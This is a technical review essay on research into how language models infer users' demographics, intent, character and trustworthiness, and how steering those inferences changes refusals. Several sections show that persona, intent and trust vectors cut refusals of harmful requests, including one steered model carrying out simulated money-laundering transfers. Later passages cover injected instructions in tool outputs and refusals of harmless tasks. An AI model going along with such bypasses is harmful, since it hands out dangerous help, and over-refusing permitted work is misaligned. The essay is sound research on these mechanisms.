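In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the mismatch between reading and steering. They had a model answer multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 58,000 conversations. They then compressed its activations into a short vector from which a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, could reproduce the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes read the user's attributes slightly better from the raw activations than from the short vector. But steering with the raw activations changed the model's answer about the user in only 21 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for the short vector.

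The short vector probably steered better because Holmov and colleagues trained it to change the second copy's answers, which favours signals that later layers use. But steering one attribute also changed the model's answers about the other twelve, 37 per cent of the time on average.

### Inferences from indirect cues

Names, jobs and hobbies are enough to trigger demographic inferences. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. They then applied the probes to messages that stated none of these attributes. In Magistral, a French 24-billion-parameter model, the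 gender probe ranked a typically male and a typically female first name correctly about 99 per cent of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the probe's gender scores for users' occupations had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the real share of women in those jobs.

These inferences can change a model's answers even when it refuses to use the same information stated openly. When users asked GPT-5 for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it refused more than 98 per cent of the time and asked for more context. When its saved memory listed only a sport the user played, it chose between the two jobs on offer. It picked the stereotypically male job in 83 per cent of cases if the sport was associated with men, and in 63 per cent if it was associated with women. The saved detail affected the choice without any relationship between the model and the user.

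Indirect cues can also outweigh what users say about themselves. In experiments by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, simulated users introduced themselves as members of one group, then talked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with another. In Gemma 2 9B, for several combinations of race or gender groups, the probe identified the user as a member of the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and of the stated group in 24 to 39 per cent. When users gave no demographic information and asked the model their gender or race, it named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. Asking a model about its user is therefore a poor way to check what its activations contain.

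### What the model infers and what is true

All these probes need labels, and a user's real attributes may be the wrong labels, because a model can act on a mistaken inference about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation that studies the internals of AI systems, addressed this problem in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They defined a model's revealed belief as whatever it assumes in its answers to later requests. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

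They then trained decoders to read such beliefs. Each decoder is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to take in the original's activations and answer questions about them in words. On real conversations from a dataset called PRISM, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73 per cent of the time, and the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the actual gender 56 per cent of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder was 47 per cent accurate, compared with 26 per cent for direct open questions and 6 per cent for direct multiple-choice questions.

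The follow-up request used to measure a revealed belief can itself create that belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests without a heavy bias, a mock encyclopedia entry and an obituary, and those worked only for gender in the smaller model. They also dropped conversations where the two requests gave different answers, so the 73 per cent applies only to users about whom the model was fairly consistent.

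The decoders showed the same split between reading and steering. A decoder using activations from one middle layer read attributes about as well as one using every layer, but steering through it changed the model's behaviour much less. Another test gives better evidence that the decoders read something the model uses. Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons linked to particular countries, including 14 for France, and increased their activation. Both the model's answers and the decoder's reading shifted towards France, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained decoders end to end to predict a model's behaviour.

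Real conversations contain far weaker demographic signals than synthetic ones. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on two collections of real chats whose users had reported their own demographics. The probes generally beat simple baselines in some later layers but were still weak. For Gemma 3 12B on the larger collection, F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms, with 1 being perfect) were mostly below 0.3. A much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, read the PRISM conversations and guessed the users' demographics directly. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

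The models may still infer users' attributes despite these weak results, because the probes' labels were the users' real attributes and a model's inferences may be wrong. But in real chats, these inferences seem to matter less than the topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added questions about pay, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups was at most $571. Salaries recommended after two individual conversations could differ by $20,000, and the topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the answers. Holding the topic fixed is therefore especially important in a test of friendliness.

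### Stated and natural cues

Many studies have users state the attribute being probed, which avoids the messiness of real conversations. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained this way still work when users don't state it. They trained one set of probes on messages that opened with a stated cue, such as a remark about not having much money. They trained the other on real conversations and adversarial prompts, using the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels. The table gives each set's F1 score, averaged over 13 attributes. Random guessing would score about 0.34.

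| Model | Trained on stated cues, tested on stated cues | Trained on stated cues, tested on natural text | Trained on natural text, tested on stated cues | Trained on natural text, tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on stated cues and barely better than chance on ordinary text. The comparison somewhat favours the second set of probes, because their training labels came from the same multiple-choice questions as the labels in the natural test. That advantage can't explain why they also did fairly well on stated cues, where the labels came from the cues themselves.

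### How readings change over a conversation

Probes can usually still read facts that a user stated early in a conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found very little decay over five or more turns. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández followed conversations for six rounds after the user's introduction. Their probes stayed above 90 per cent accuracy for every attribute in Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy for age fell to 67 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. The probes were trained only on introductions, so part of that fall could come from applying them to longer text. But OLMo also became less able to answer questions that depended on the user's age, which suggests that some of the information had become harder for the model to use.

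A model's inferences about a user can build up gradually or change quickly. After users talked about stereotypically Asian interests for six rounds, the probe on Llama classified them as Asian in 25 per cent of conversations, and in none when the topics were neutral. The blog post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that in the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the age reading switched at once when a new user was announced, and within one or two turns when the user changed abruptly without an announcement. A reader commented that the probe might have picked up the answer from the topic of the conversation and the unfinished sentence used to take the reading. In *What gives you away*, another informal study of the same model, adding a single emoji changed the gender estimate more than any other edit tested.

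If warmth behaves like these inferred attributes, a reading taken after forty friendly turns may mostly reflect the last two. It would then measure the current mood of the exchange, and one rude message might outweigh months of friendly ones. Some changing facts about a user may also be hard to find. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) looked for a representation of the user's current beliefs in multi-turn chats and found no easily accessible subspace for them.

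### Trust as a concept and trust in this user

A model can represent the concept of trust without trusting its user. To follow a novel about a widow who trusts a dishonest lawyer, a model needs some representation of trust. A probe trained on such passages might detect that concept accurately, but it could also give a high reading when a user complains that their sister trusts her accountant too much. To show that a probe measures the assistant's trust in this user, a researcher would need conversations in which that trust differs from the trust being discussed, much as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti separated poor users from their rich neighbours. The reading would also have to predict whether the assistant acts on claims it cannot check.

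One of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes, AI trust, describes how far the user trusts AI, not how far the assistant trusts the user. It matters here because its direction, from sceptical to trusting users, is similar to three others: hostile to conversational, adversarial to benign, and low to high tolerance of errors. The four directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Hostile versus conversational style is the closest of the 13 attributes to warmth, so a probe for warmth might be detecting the user's apparent good intentions, which would already be expected to affect refusals.

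The training data may explain some of this overlap. More than half of it was adversarial prompts written to get past safety training, and the rest was ordinary chats. If a model described the people behind the adversarial prompts as hostile, sceptical and ill-intentioned, each of the four directions would mostly separate adversarial prompts from ordinary chats. Testing this would require users who are rude but harmless, or charming but malicious. A single axis may also be too simple a description, since *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* finds that user personas occupy subspaces of several dimensions.

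A stranger may already be close to the benign end of that axis. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector in each model, the probes classed that user as benign with 0.98 confidence. If so, an ordinary friendly user can't look much more benign than a stranger, and any effect of friendliness would be easier to detect when the request itself casts doubt on the user's intentions.

### Tenure

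None of the attribute lists used by Chen, Bouchaud, Yan, Holmov, Neplenbroek and their colleagues includes how long the user has known the assistant. The nearest label is in PRISM, which records participants' familiarity with language models in general, but someone who often uses chatbots can still be new to a particular assistant. Recognising who a user is also differs from tracking how familiar they are with the assistant. *User awareness in frontier models* (2026) gives models the user's name and email address, which could identify someone the assistant has never spoken to.

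Studies of how probe readings change over turns come closest to testing whether models track a user's tenure, but they mostly test whether probes can still read a fixed fact, such as the user being 16, as the conversation grows. Tenure increases with every message, so the model would have to keep updating it.

Even a very simple mechanism would let a probe for tenure succeed on length alone. Suppose one attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and picks up a signal of 1 from the first token and 0 from the rest. Its output after $n$ tokens is

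$$\frac{1}{n}(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

At 200 tokens a turn, that is 0.0025 after two turns and 0.000125 after forty. A probe with a threshold of 0.001 would perfectly separate new conversations from long ones, although the head's output depends only on the amount of text. Real models have many better ways to track position, which they need for ordinary language. Longer conversations also contain more markers between turns, more assistant replies and usually more topics, and a probe could use any of these.

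Probe readings can drift as a conversation gets longer, even when the user reveals nothing. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built neutral conversations in which users never mentioned their age. As these conversations went on, the probes on Llama and Gemma became more likely to class the user as a child, and the readings for other attributes in Gemma became more random. A rise in a familiarity probe's score over forty turns could be the same kind of drift.

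The amount of text a model receives sometimes doesn't match how long the user has been talking to the assistant. The office manager's five months of conversation might reach the model as three short notes, while a stranger's first afternoon of debugging could fill thousands of lines. A probe that relies on length would classify the stranger as the old acquaintance. Training the probe on short messages in which users say how long they have been talking to the assistant would remove the link with length. But in Holmov and colleagues' tests, probes trained on such stated cues barely beat chance on natural text.

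## Steering the user's inferred character

A model might infer that a user is well-intentioned and still refuse the same requests it would refuse from anyone else. To test whether the inference affects refusals, researchers have to change it while keeping the request the same. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for the user's character in *Who's asking?*, which started this line of work.

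### Stated and steered personas

Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google Research began with about 500 blatantly harmful requests that they expected Llama 2 13B Chat to refuse. They had another language model rewrite the requests to sound less suspicious, and held out 100 of the rewritten requests for testing. Llama answered 39 per cent of these when it had no information about the user. The rewriting had made roughly a tenth of them harmless, and Llama answered nearly all of those, so its response rate on the harmful ones was closer to 30 per cent.

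The main user personas formed four opposing pairs, each with one prosocial and one antisocial persona (curious and close-minded, altruistic and selfish, power-avoidant and power-seeking, law-abiding and unlawful). A person who prefers coffee to tea served as a baseline, since that preference shouldn't affect whether a request is safe to answer.

In the stated condition, about 100 first-person sentences describing the persona came before the request. In the steered condition, the prompt contained only the request, and the researchers added a persona vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. To build the vector, they turned each sentence into a yes-or-no question that users might ask about themselves and averaged the difference between the model's activations for a yes answer and for a no answer. Adding the selfish vector should make the model treat the user as selfish,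 and subtracting it should do the opposite.

The table shows the percentage of the 100 requests that Llama answered. The last row uses statements about refusing to answer instead of a persona.

| Persona | Stated | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
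| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Prefers coffee | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Refusal | 25 | 32 | 42 |

Subtracting the selfish vector had the largest effect, raising the response rate from 39 to 53 per cent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report this 14-point rise as a 35 per cent increase relative to the baseline. The rise came from the harmful requests, where the rate went from about 30 to about 50 per cent.

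The smaller differences in the table mean little. With 100 requests, a rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 6-point rise from adding the coffee vector could be due to chance. The researchers also chose which layer to steer based on the highest response rates across their experiments, which would tend to inflate the best results.

### Why claims of good character mostly failed

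Users gained little by claiming to be good. Only the curious persona raised the response rate significantly, and users who called themselves law-abiding got slightly fewer answers than users who said nothing about themselves. Admitting to bad character had a much larger effect. Users who called themselves unlawful got answers to only 13 per cent of requests.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats users' claims of virtue as suspect but their admissions of vice as credible. That would be sensible, because someone planning harm has a reason to claim virtue but not to admit vice. A hundred sentences of self-description before an odd request might also look like an attempt at manipulation.

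They find support for this in the harmless requests, which the model also refused more often after most self-descriptions. This evidence is weak, because there were only about ten harmless requests. When the user claimed to be altruistic or law-abiding, the model answered about one fewer of them. Only a few personas had a large effect, such as the unlawful one, which cut the response rate on harmless requests to about 30 per cent.

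Steering may have worked better than users' statements about themselves because it gives the model no claim to doubt. But the table doesn't show that steering towards a virtue works better than claiming it. Adding the altruistic vector gave a response rate of 38 per cent, the same as claiming to be altruistic. Steering raised the rate mainly when it subtracted a vice, and the researchers did not test the matching statement, in which a user denies being selfish.

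Adding altruism and subtracting selfishness had very different effects, which is odd because both should make the user seem kinder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two asymmetrically. Alternatively, every vector may partly encode answering yes, because each was made by subtracting "no" activations from "yes" activations. Averaging over added and subtracted vectors should roughly cancel that component. Across the eight personas, the average response rate is 43 per cent when steering towards good character and 32 per cent when steering towards bad character. I think this 11-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of inferred character than the result for the single most effective vector. Most of the gap lies below the baseline of 39 per cent, so the evidence that seeming bad increases refusals is stronger than the evidence that seeming good reduces them.

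### How far to trust the numbers

An automatic judge decided whether each reply counted as an answer. To check it, the researchers had people rate replies as harmful or safe, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The human raters reached an alpha of 0.415, so they disagreed more than half as often as they would have by chance. Including the automatic judge lowered alpha to 0.378, so the judge agreed with the human raters only slightly less than they agreed with each other. Random rating errors tend to hide real differences rather than create them, so a systematic error would be more worrying. The judge counted a reply as an answer even if it only showed willingness, and steering could make replies sound more willing without making them more harmful.

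The results may not carry over to other models either. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a preliminary test on Gemma 7B, another old model, gave less clear results. Gemma's response rate was 78 per cent with the coffee vector, a control, added and 58 per cent with it subtracted. That gap is larger than the one for altruism (81 and 64 per cent). The test counted a request as answered if the model answered it with steering at any of several layers, which inflates all of these rates. Even so, because the control changed the refusal rate by 20 points, it is hard to attribute the other vectors' effects to the user's character.

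Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector raised Llama's response rate only to 42 per cent, and they concluded that manipulating the user's persona works better than acting on refusal directly. This headline claim looks weaker in light of later work. In the same year, Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing a single direction. Arditi's team built their vector by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, while Ghandeharioun's compared yes and no answers to questions about whether the assistant saw fit to respond. Ghandeharioun's vectors for refusing and complying should have been opposites, but they pointed in broadly similar directions at every layer. They therefore probably encoded much of the question format, which may also help explain why the selfish vector closely resembled the refusal vector. The weak result suggests that this refusal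 vector was poor rather than that refusal is hard to steer.

### From character to motive

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also asked why models answer more requests from users who seem kinder. They used Patchscopes, a method that has a model describe activations in words. The researcher takes activations from one prompt, inserts them in place of a dummy word in a second prompt, and lets the model continue. If the researcher uses the second prompt to ask for the motive behind a request, the continuation shows what motive the model infers from the inserted activations.

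They applied this to harmful requests, adding or subtracting the selfish vector. After subtraction, the model came up with innocent motives. It explained a request for misinformation about a current event as a fictional study meant to make readers think critically. It interpreted a request about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help someone relax.

To measure the change, they had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

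$$s = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}$$

The effect of steering is the value of $s$ with the vector minus its value without it. For example, if steering changed the two probabilities from 0.03 and 0.05 to 0.06 and 0.02, $s$ would go from −0.25 to 0.5, a shift of 0.75. Subtracting the selfish vector gave higher values of $s$ than adding it.

This suggests that the model infers that the user is decent, so it interprets the request as having an innocent purpose and is less likely to refuse. This resembles the intent legitimation that Guo and colleagues proposed for assistants with memory.

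The Patchscopes results don't establish this route, though. In the open-ended tests, the researchers took the activations from the same layer where they had just added or subtracted the vector. This gave the original model no later layers in which to reinterpret the request, so the description may partly reflect the vector itself. They also didn't restore the suspicious reading to see whether refusals returned, which a test of mediation would require.

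Alternatively, the vector may change the assistant's own character. Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked that their vectors changed the model's view of the user by having the model judge whether a user who had only said hello showed each trait. Steering generally moved the judgement in the expected direction, but the assistant's character could have changed too. One of the Patchscopes outputs suggests that it did. When the researchers subtracted the selfish vector from a neutral phrase about what "they" are likely to do, the model described someone who asks permission before accessing your files, explains their capabilities and offers to schedule your appointments. That sounds much more like an AI assistant than a user. A less selfish assistant might be more eager to help, and Zhong and Li have since found that steering the assistant's persona can suppress refusal.

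### Steering intent in a newer model

Holmov and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the compressed user vector that had worked well for steering the model's answers about its user. They changed the inferred intent from adversarial to benign without changing the request. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, refusals fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Steering by the same amount in random directions lowered refusals to 87 per cent, as did changing the user's inferred gender. About 25 points of the 36-point drop therefore seem specific to the intent direction. Steering also raised the specificity of the replies from 1.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, so it did more than remove apologies.

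The intent direction may reflect the request more than the person making it. Much of the training data was adversarial prompts, so the direction could largely run from harmful to harmless requests. Steering along it might then make the model treat a request as harmless, whoever is asking.

The user's inferred intent predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether the model would refuse each of 390 prompts. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt looks more adversarial than a randomly chosen answered one, was 0.94. This result has the same problem, because the prompt was all the model knew about the user. Asking for something dangerous makes a user look ill-intentioned, so this accuracy would be unsurprising even if the model never considered the user separately from the request.

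*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the inferred user in more detail, dividing user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. If emotion and intent really are separate, a model could represent a user as friendly without representing them as well-meaning.

A user's position along directions in these persona subspaces predicts whether the model refuses an individual prompt. Steering the model along these directions changed the user profile it inferred, but the study does not report a change in refusals. The study therefore adds to the evidence that models represent users in a structured way, but not to the evidence that this representation causes refusals.

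### Judgements the model reaches without steering

Ordinary text can also change how suspicious a model is of its user, even when the refusal rate stays the same. *User awareness in frontier models* tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users, some famous and some invented, along with borderline requests. The model refused famous people in AI outright about as often as it refused ordinary users, but it varied in how often it questioned their motives or asked for a justification. It was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 7.3 percentage points less often than of an ordinary user, and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often than of an ordinary user, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

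Some large differences would turn up by chance among 280 people, and a repeat with another model, GLM-5.2, found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. Still, a study of rapport that counted only refusals could miss effects like these. The experiment also compared recognised users with users whom the prompt described as working in AI alignment. The description changed Claude's behaviour too, but turning off reasoning reduced its effect much more than the effect of recognition. This fits the idea that an explicit claim about a user affects a model differently from something the model has inferred.

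A model's expectations about users in general also affect how it judges a particular user. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The sets of documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios and differed mainly in the motive they gave users, such as helping others, completing a task or exploiting people. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intent in 78 per cent of benign requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. It also revised this judgement less when shown a user's earlier requests. The same friendly history could therefore improve one model's judgement of a user more than another's, depending on what each model expects of users in general.

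### How character relates to familiarity

One way a relationship could affect refusals is by changing the model's estimate of the user's character. If that is the only way, the model only needs to retain the estimate it formed from months of civil, honest messages, and doesn't need to represent the relationship itself.

Character and familiarity can also vary independently. A first message can make a stranger seem altruistic, and a user can chat warmly for months while describing how they cheat their customers. Character should also carry over between assistants, unlike a relationship. If the office manager from the earlier example showed a new assistant her five months of conversations with the old one, the new assistant would have nearly the same evidence about her character but no history with her. If the new assistant's refusals dropped as much as the old one's had, that would suggest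 the drop came from what the conversations revealed about her.

None of these steering experiments directly changed tenure or warmth, although Holmov and colleagues' intent direction may have included some warmth. They tell us about perceived trustworthiness, mainly its good-intent and integrity parts, since selfishness and lawfulness have little to do with competence. They tested whether the model answered a harmful request, not whether it acted on a claim it couldn't check, so they don't measure trust.

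## Steering the assistant's trust in its user

*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) steered how readily assistants rely on claims they can't check. One of the six models refused 70 per cent of harmful tasks at the lowest trust setting and 6 per cent at the highest, while another's refusal rate hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence so far that trust can affect refusals, but it doesn't show whether a friendly or long-standing relationship would produce that trust.

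### Trust as a decision to rely on someone

These experiments use a definition of trust from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. An accountant who signs off a report without checking a colleague's figures trusts the colleague in this sense, because she will take the blame if the figures are wrong.

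Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from perceived trustworthiness, which they divided into ability, benevolence (good intent) and integrity. The accountant might rate her colleague highly on all three and still check the figures, because a mistake would be too serious. Mayer and colleagues also treated taking the risk as a result of trust, not as trust itself. Lasnier and colleagues merge trust and risk-taking, and count an assistant as trusting its user whenever it acts on a claim it can't check.

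In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) examined how three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters encode perceived trustworthiness when reading web-like narratives.

### Pairs of replies that differ in reliance

Lasnier and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each ending with a user message and followed by two alternative replies. Both replies help with the request, but only one relies on what the user said. The other shows distrust by answering in a way that still works if the user is wrong, rather than by refusing.

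The conversations cover three kinds of situation for each part of trustworthiness:

- Ability: the user claims a role or credential, reports having finished a preparatory step, or supplies material such as part of an error log.
- Benevolence: the request affects someone else, puts the user's own money or job at risk, or produces something the user will send or run unchanged.
- Integrity: the user's account changes during the conversation, the user overrules an objection from the assistant, or the user has already been wrong once.

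In one of the ability conversations, a user wants to force-push their code to a repository they share with other volunteers, which means overwriting the shared copy. They say they have already told the others to delete their local copies. The trusting reply gives the command with the option `--force`, which overwrites whatever is there. The distrusting reply gives it with `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites the shared copy only if nobody else has added new work. If somebody has, `--force` destroys that work, so the trusting reply takes a risk on the user's word that the distrusting reply avoids.

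However, a careful programmer might recommend the second command to anyone, so choosing it doesn't necessarily show doubt about this user. Other pairs depend more closely on the user's claim. In one, the user says the manufacturer has emailed a new tightening torque for a bolt, contradicting the assistant's figure. The trusting reply accepts the new figure, and the distrusting one accepts it only if the updated sheet confirms it.

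Lasnier and colleagues checked 60 pairs by hand and found no refusals or unhelpful replies. They agreed with the label for the trusting reply in 88 per cent of pairs. Trusting replies averaged 165 words and distrusting ones 174, so steering probably did not work mainly by changing the length of the reply.

Both replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so no pair compares a user who deserves trust with one who doesn't. A user who has just contradicted themselves gets one trusting and one distrusting reply, and so does a user whose account is consistent. The contrast between the replies isolates the assistant's decision to rely on the user, but leaves out the evidence that would normally justify it.

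The dataset also leaves out the relationship between user and assistant. Its conversations vary in length, but no pair contrasts a new user with a familiar one, or a friendly exchange with a cold one. The closest it comes to a shared history is a set of conversations in which the user has already been wrong once.

### How the vectors are trained

For each model, Lasnier and colleagues learned one steering vector per layer and left the model's weights unchanged. They did not use difference-in-means. They adjusted the vectors until adding them made the trusting replies more likely and subtracting them made the distrusting replies more likely. The method, bi-directional preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

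$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi_d(r_{\text{trust}} \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_{\text{trust}} \mid q)} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi_d(r_{\text{distrust}} \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_{\text{distrust}} \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the conversation and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the unsteered model assigns to a reply. This probability becomes $\pi_d$ when the vectors are added ($d = 1$) or subtracted ($d = -1$), and $d$ is chosen at random during training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over conversations and both values of $d$.

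Suppose adding the vectors doubles the probability of the plain force-push reply and halves that of the cautious one. With $\beta = 1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is log 2 − log ½ = log 4, which gives $\sigma$ = 0.8 and a loss of about 0.22. Vectors with no effect would give $\sigma$ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If subtracting the vectors has exactly the opposite effect, it also gives a loss of 0.22, so the objective favours vectors whose effect reverses when their sign does.

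The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other. It would also be 0.22 if the trusting reply became half as likely and the cautious one an eighth as likely, but a model steered that way might well write something else. Lasnier and colleagues saw both replies become less likely in early runs, so for most models they added a term that rewards a high probability for the trusting reply.

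Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of vectors to act on the user's last message and another to act on the assistant's reply as the model writes it. Steering the reply shows only that the model can be pushed to write differently. Steering the user's message takes effect before the reply begins, and they regard success there as evidence that it changes how the model represents the user's trustworthiness. Both sets changed reliance by similar amounts, yet they were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.06 and 0.17, which makes it hard to call either one the model's representation of trust.

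### Whether reliance changed

Lasnier and colleagues tested the vectors on 200 conversations kept out of training. They used two sizes each of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A separate model acted as judge, comparing each steered reply with an unsteered one and picking the more trusting. In all six models, steering towards trust made replies more trusting, and steering away from it made them less so. People agreed with the judge on 78 per cent of a sample of 60 comparisons.

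All 2,000 conversations came from 90 one-line scenario sketches, so the test conversations probably resembled the training ones. But the effect does not seem to depend on English wording. Lasnier and colleagues trained separate vectors for Qwen3.5-9B on Chinese, Spanish and French translations, and the sets for different languages had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.64.

### Refusals of harmful tasks

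AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for assistants that can use tools. The table shows the percentage of its 176 public test tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Lowest trust | Lower | Unsteered | Higher | Highest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1 | 61.0 | 44.9 | 24.4 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 51.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
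| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 55.9 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.1 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 46.6 |

The effect in Llama 3.1 70B is far too large to be due to chance. Three other models show smaller falls. The change in Qwen3.5-27B is under 4 points, and with 176 tasks, each rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way. OLMo 3 7B refused most often when unsteered, so lowering trust made it refuse slightly less.

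The models refused less often but still finished few harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 70B's average harm score, which gives credit for partial completion, rose from 25.5 out of 100 without steering to 42.5 at the highest trust setting, but the model fully completed only 2.3 per cent of the tasks. It also completed only 6.8 per cent of the matched harmless tasks, so the low completion rate mostly reflects its limits as an agent.

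The trust vectors must do more than increase the model's belief in what users say. In one AgentHarm task, the user openly asks for help laundering money. An assistant that believed this user would still have a good reason to refuse, since the user has admitted to a crime. OLMo 3.1 32B refused the request when unsteered, but at the highest trust setting it made the transfers in a simulated environment. The vectors may lead the model to assume a better motive, or simply make it more willing to follow instructions.

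### The cost on harmless tasks

Lowering trust also made the assistants worse at harmless tasks. The table compares average scores, out of 100, on AgentHarm's harmful tasks and on their harmless counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks, unsteered | Harmful tasks, lowest trust | Harmless tasks, unsteered | Harmless tasks, lowest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.5 | 11.2 | 44.8 | 35.0 |
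| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 41.9 | 48.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.6 | 16.3 | 68.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.5 | 26.9 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.9 | 7.1 | 41.7 | 23.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.4 | 1.7 | 30.3 | 7.2 |

In OLMo 3 7B, the two scores fell by almost the same proportion, 80 per cent for harmful tasks and 76 per cent for harmless ones. The steered model did not refuse either kind of task more often, so it seems to have become bad at completing tasks in general. The drop in its harmful-task score therefore has little to do with trust in the user.

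A general loss of ability can't explain the results for Llama 3.1 70B. At the milder of the two distrust settings, its refusals of harmful tasks rose by 16 points, while its score on harmless tasks fell by only 3. The same setting lowered the other models' scores on harmless tasks by 1 to 12 points. Reasoning before acting may reduce this loss. At the lowest trust setting, Qwen3.5-9B lost 5 points on harmless tasks with its reasoning trace on, compared with 15 with it off. Steering still changed how often the model refused harmful tasks when the trace was on.

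Raising trust to the highest setting improved every model's score on harmless tasks by 1 to 8 points. That fits the idea that the vectors partly control how readily an assistant carries out any task.

### Which text the steering acts on

Lasnier and colleagues trained these vectors on the user's last message only, but in the main tests they added them to every user message and every tool output, such as a web page or an email the assistant had opened. The fall in refusals from 70 to 6 per cent therefore reflects greater trust in tool outputs as well as in the user.

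Steering the user's message probably accounts for much of that fall. In the published AgentHarm examples, the unsteered model refused before calling any tool, so there was no tool output to steer at that point. But Lasnier and colleagues don't report AgentHarm refusals with only the user's messages steered, so the exact share is unknown.

Lasnier and colleagues separated trust in the user from trust in tool outputs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the user's request is harmless and an attacker has hidden an instruction in a tool output. Steering trust in both to the lowest setting cut the attack success rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 14.3 to 1.1 per cent. Steering only the user's messages raised it to 21.2 per cent. Lowering trust in the user alone made none of the six models safer. The researchers suggest that an assistant that trusts its user less may rely more on tool outputs, including the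 one with the attack.

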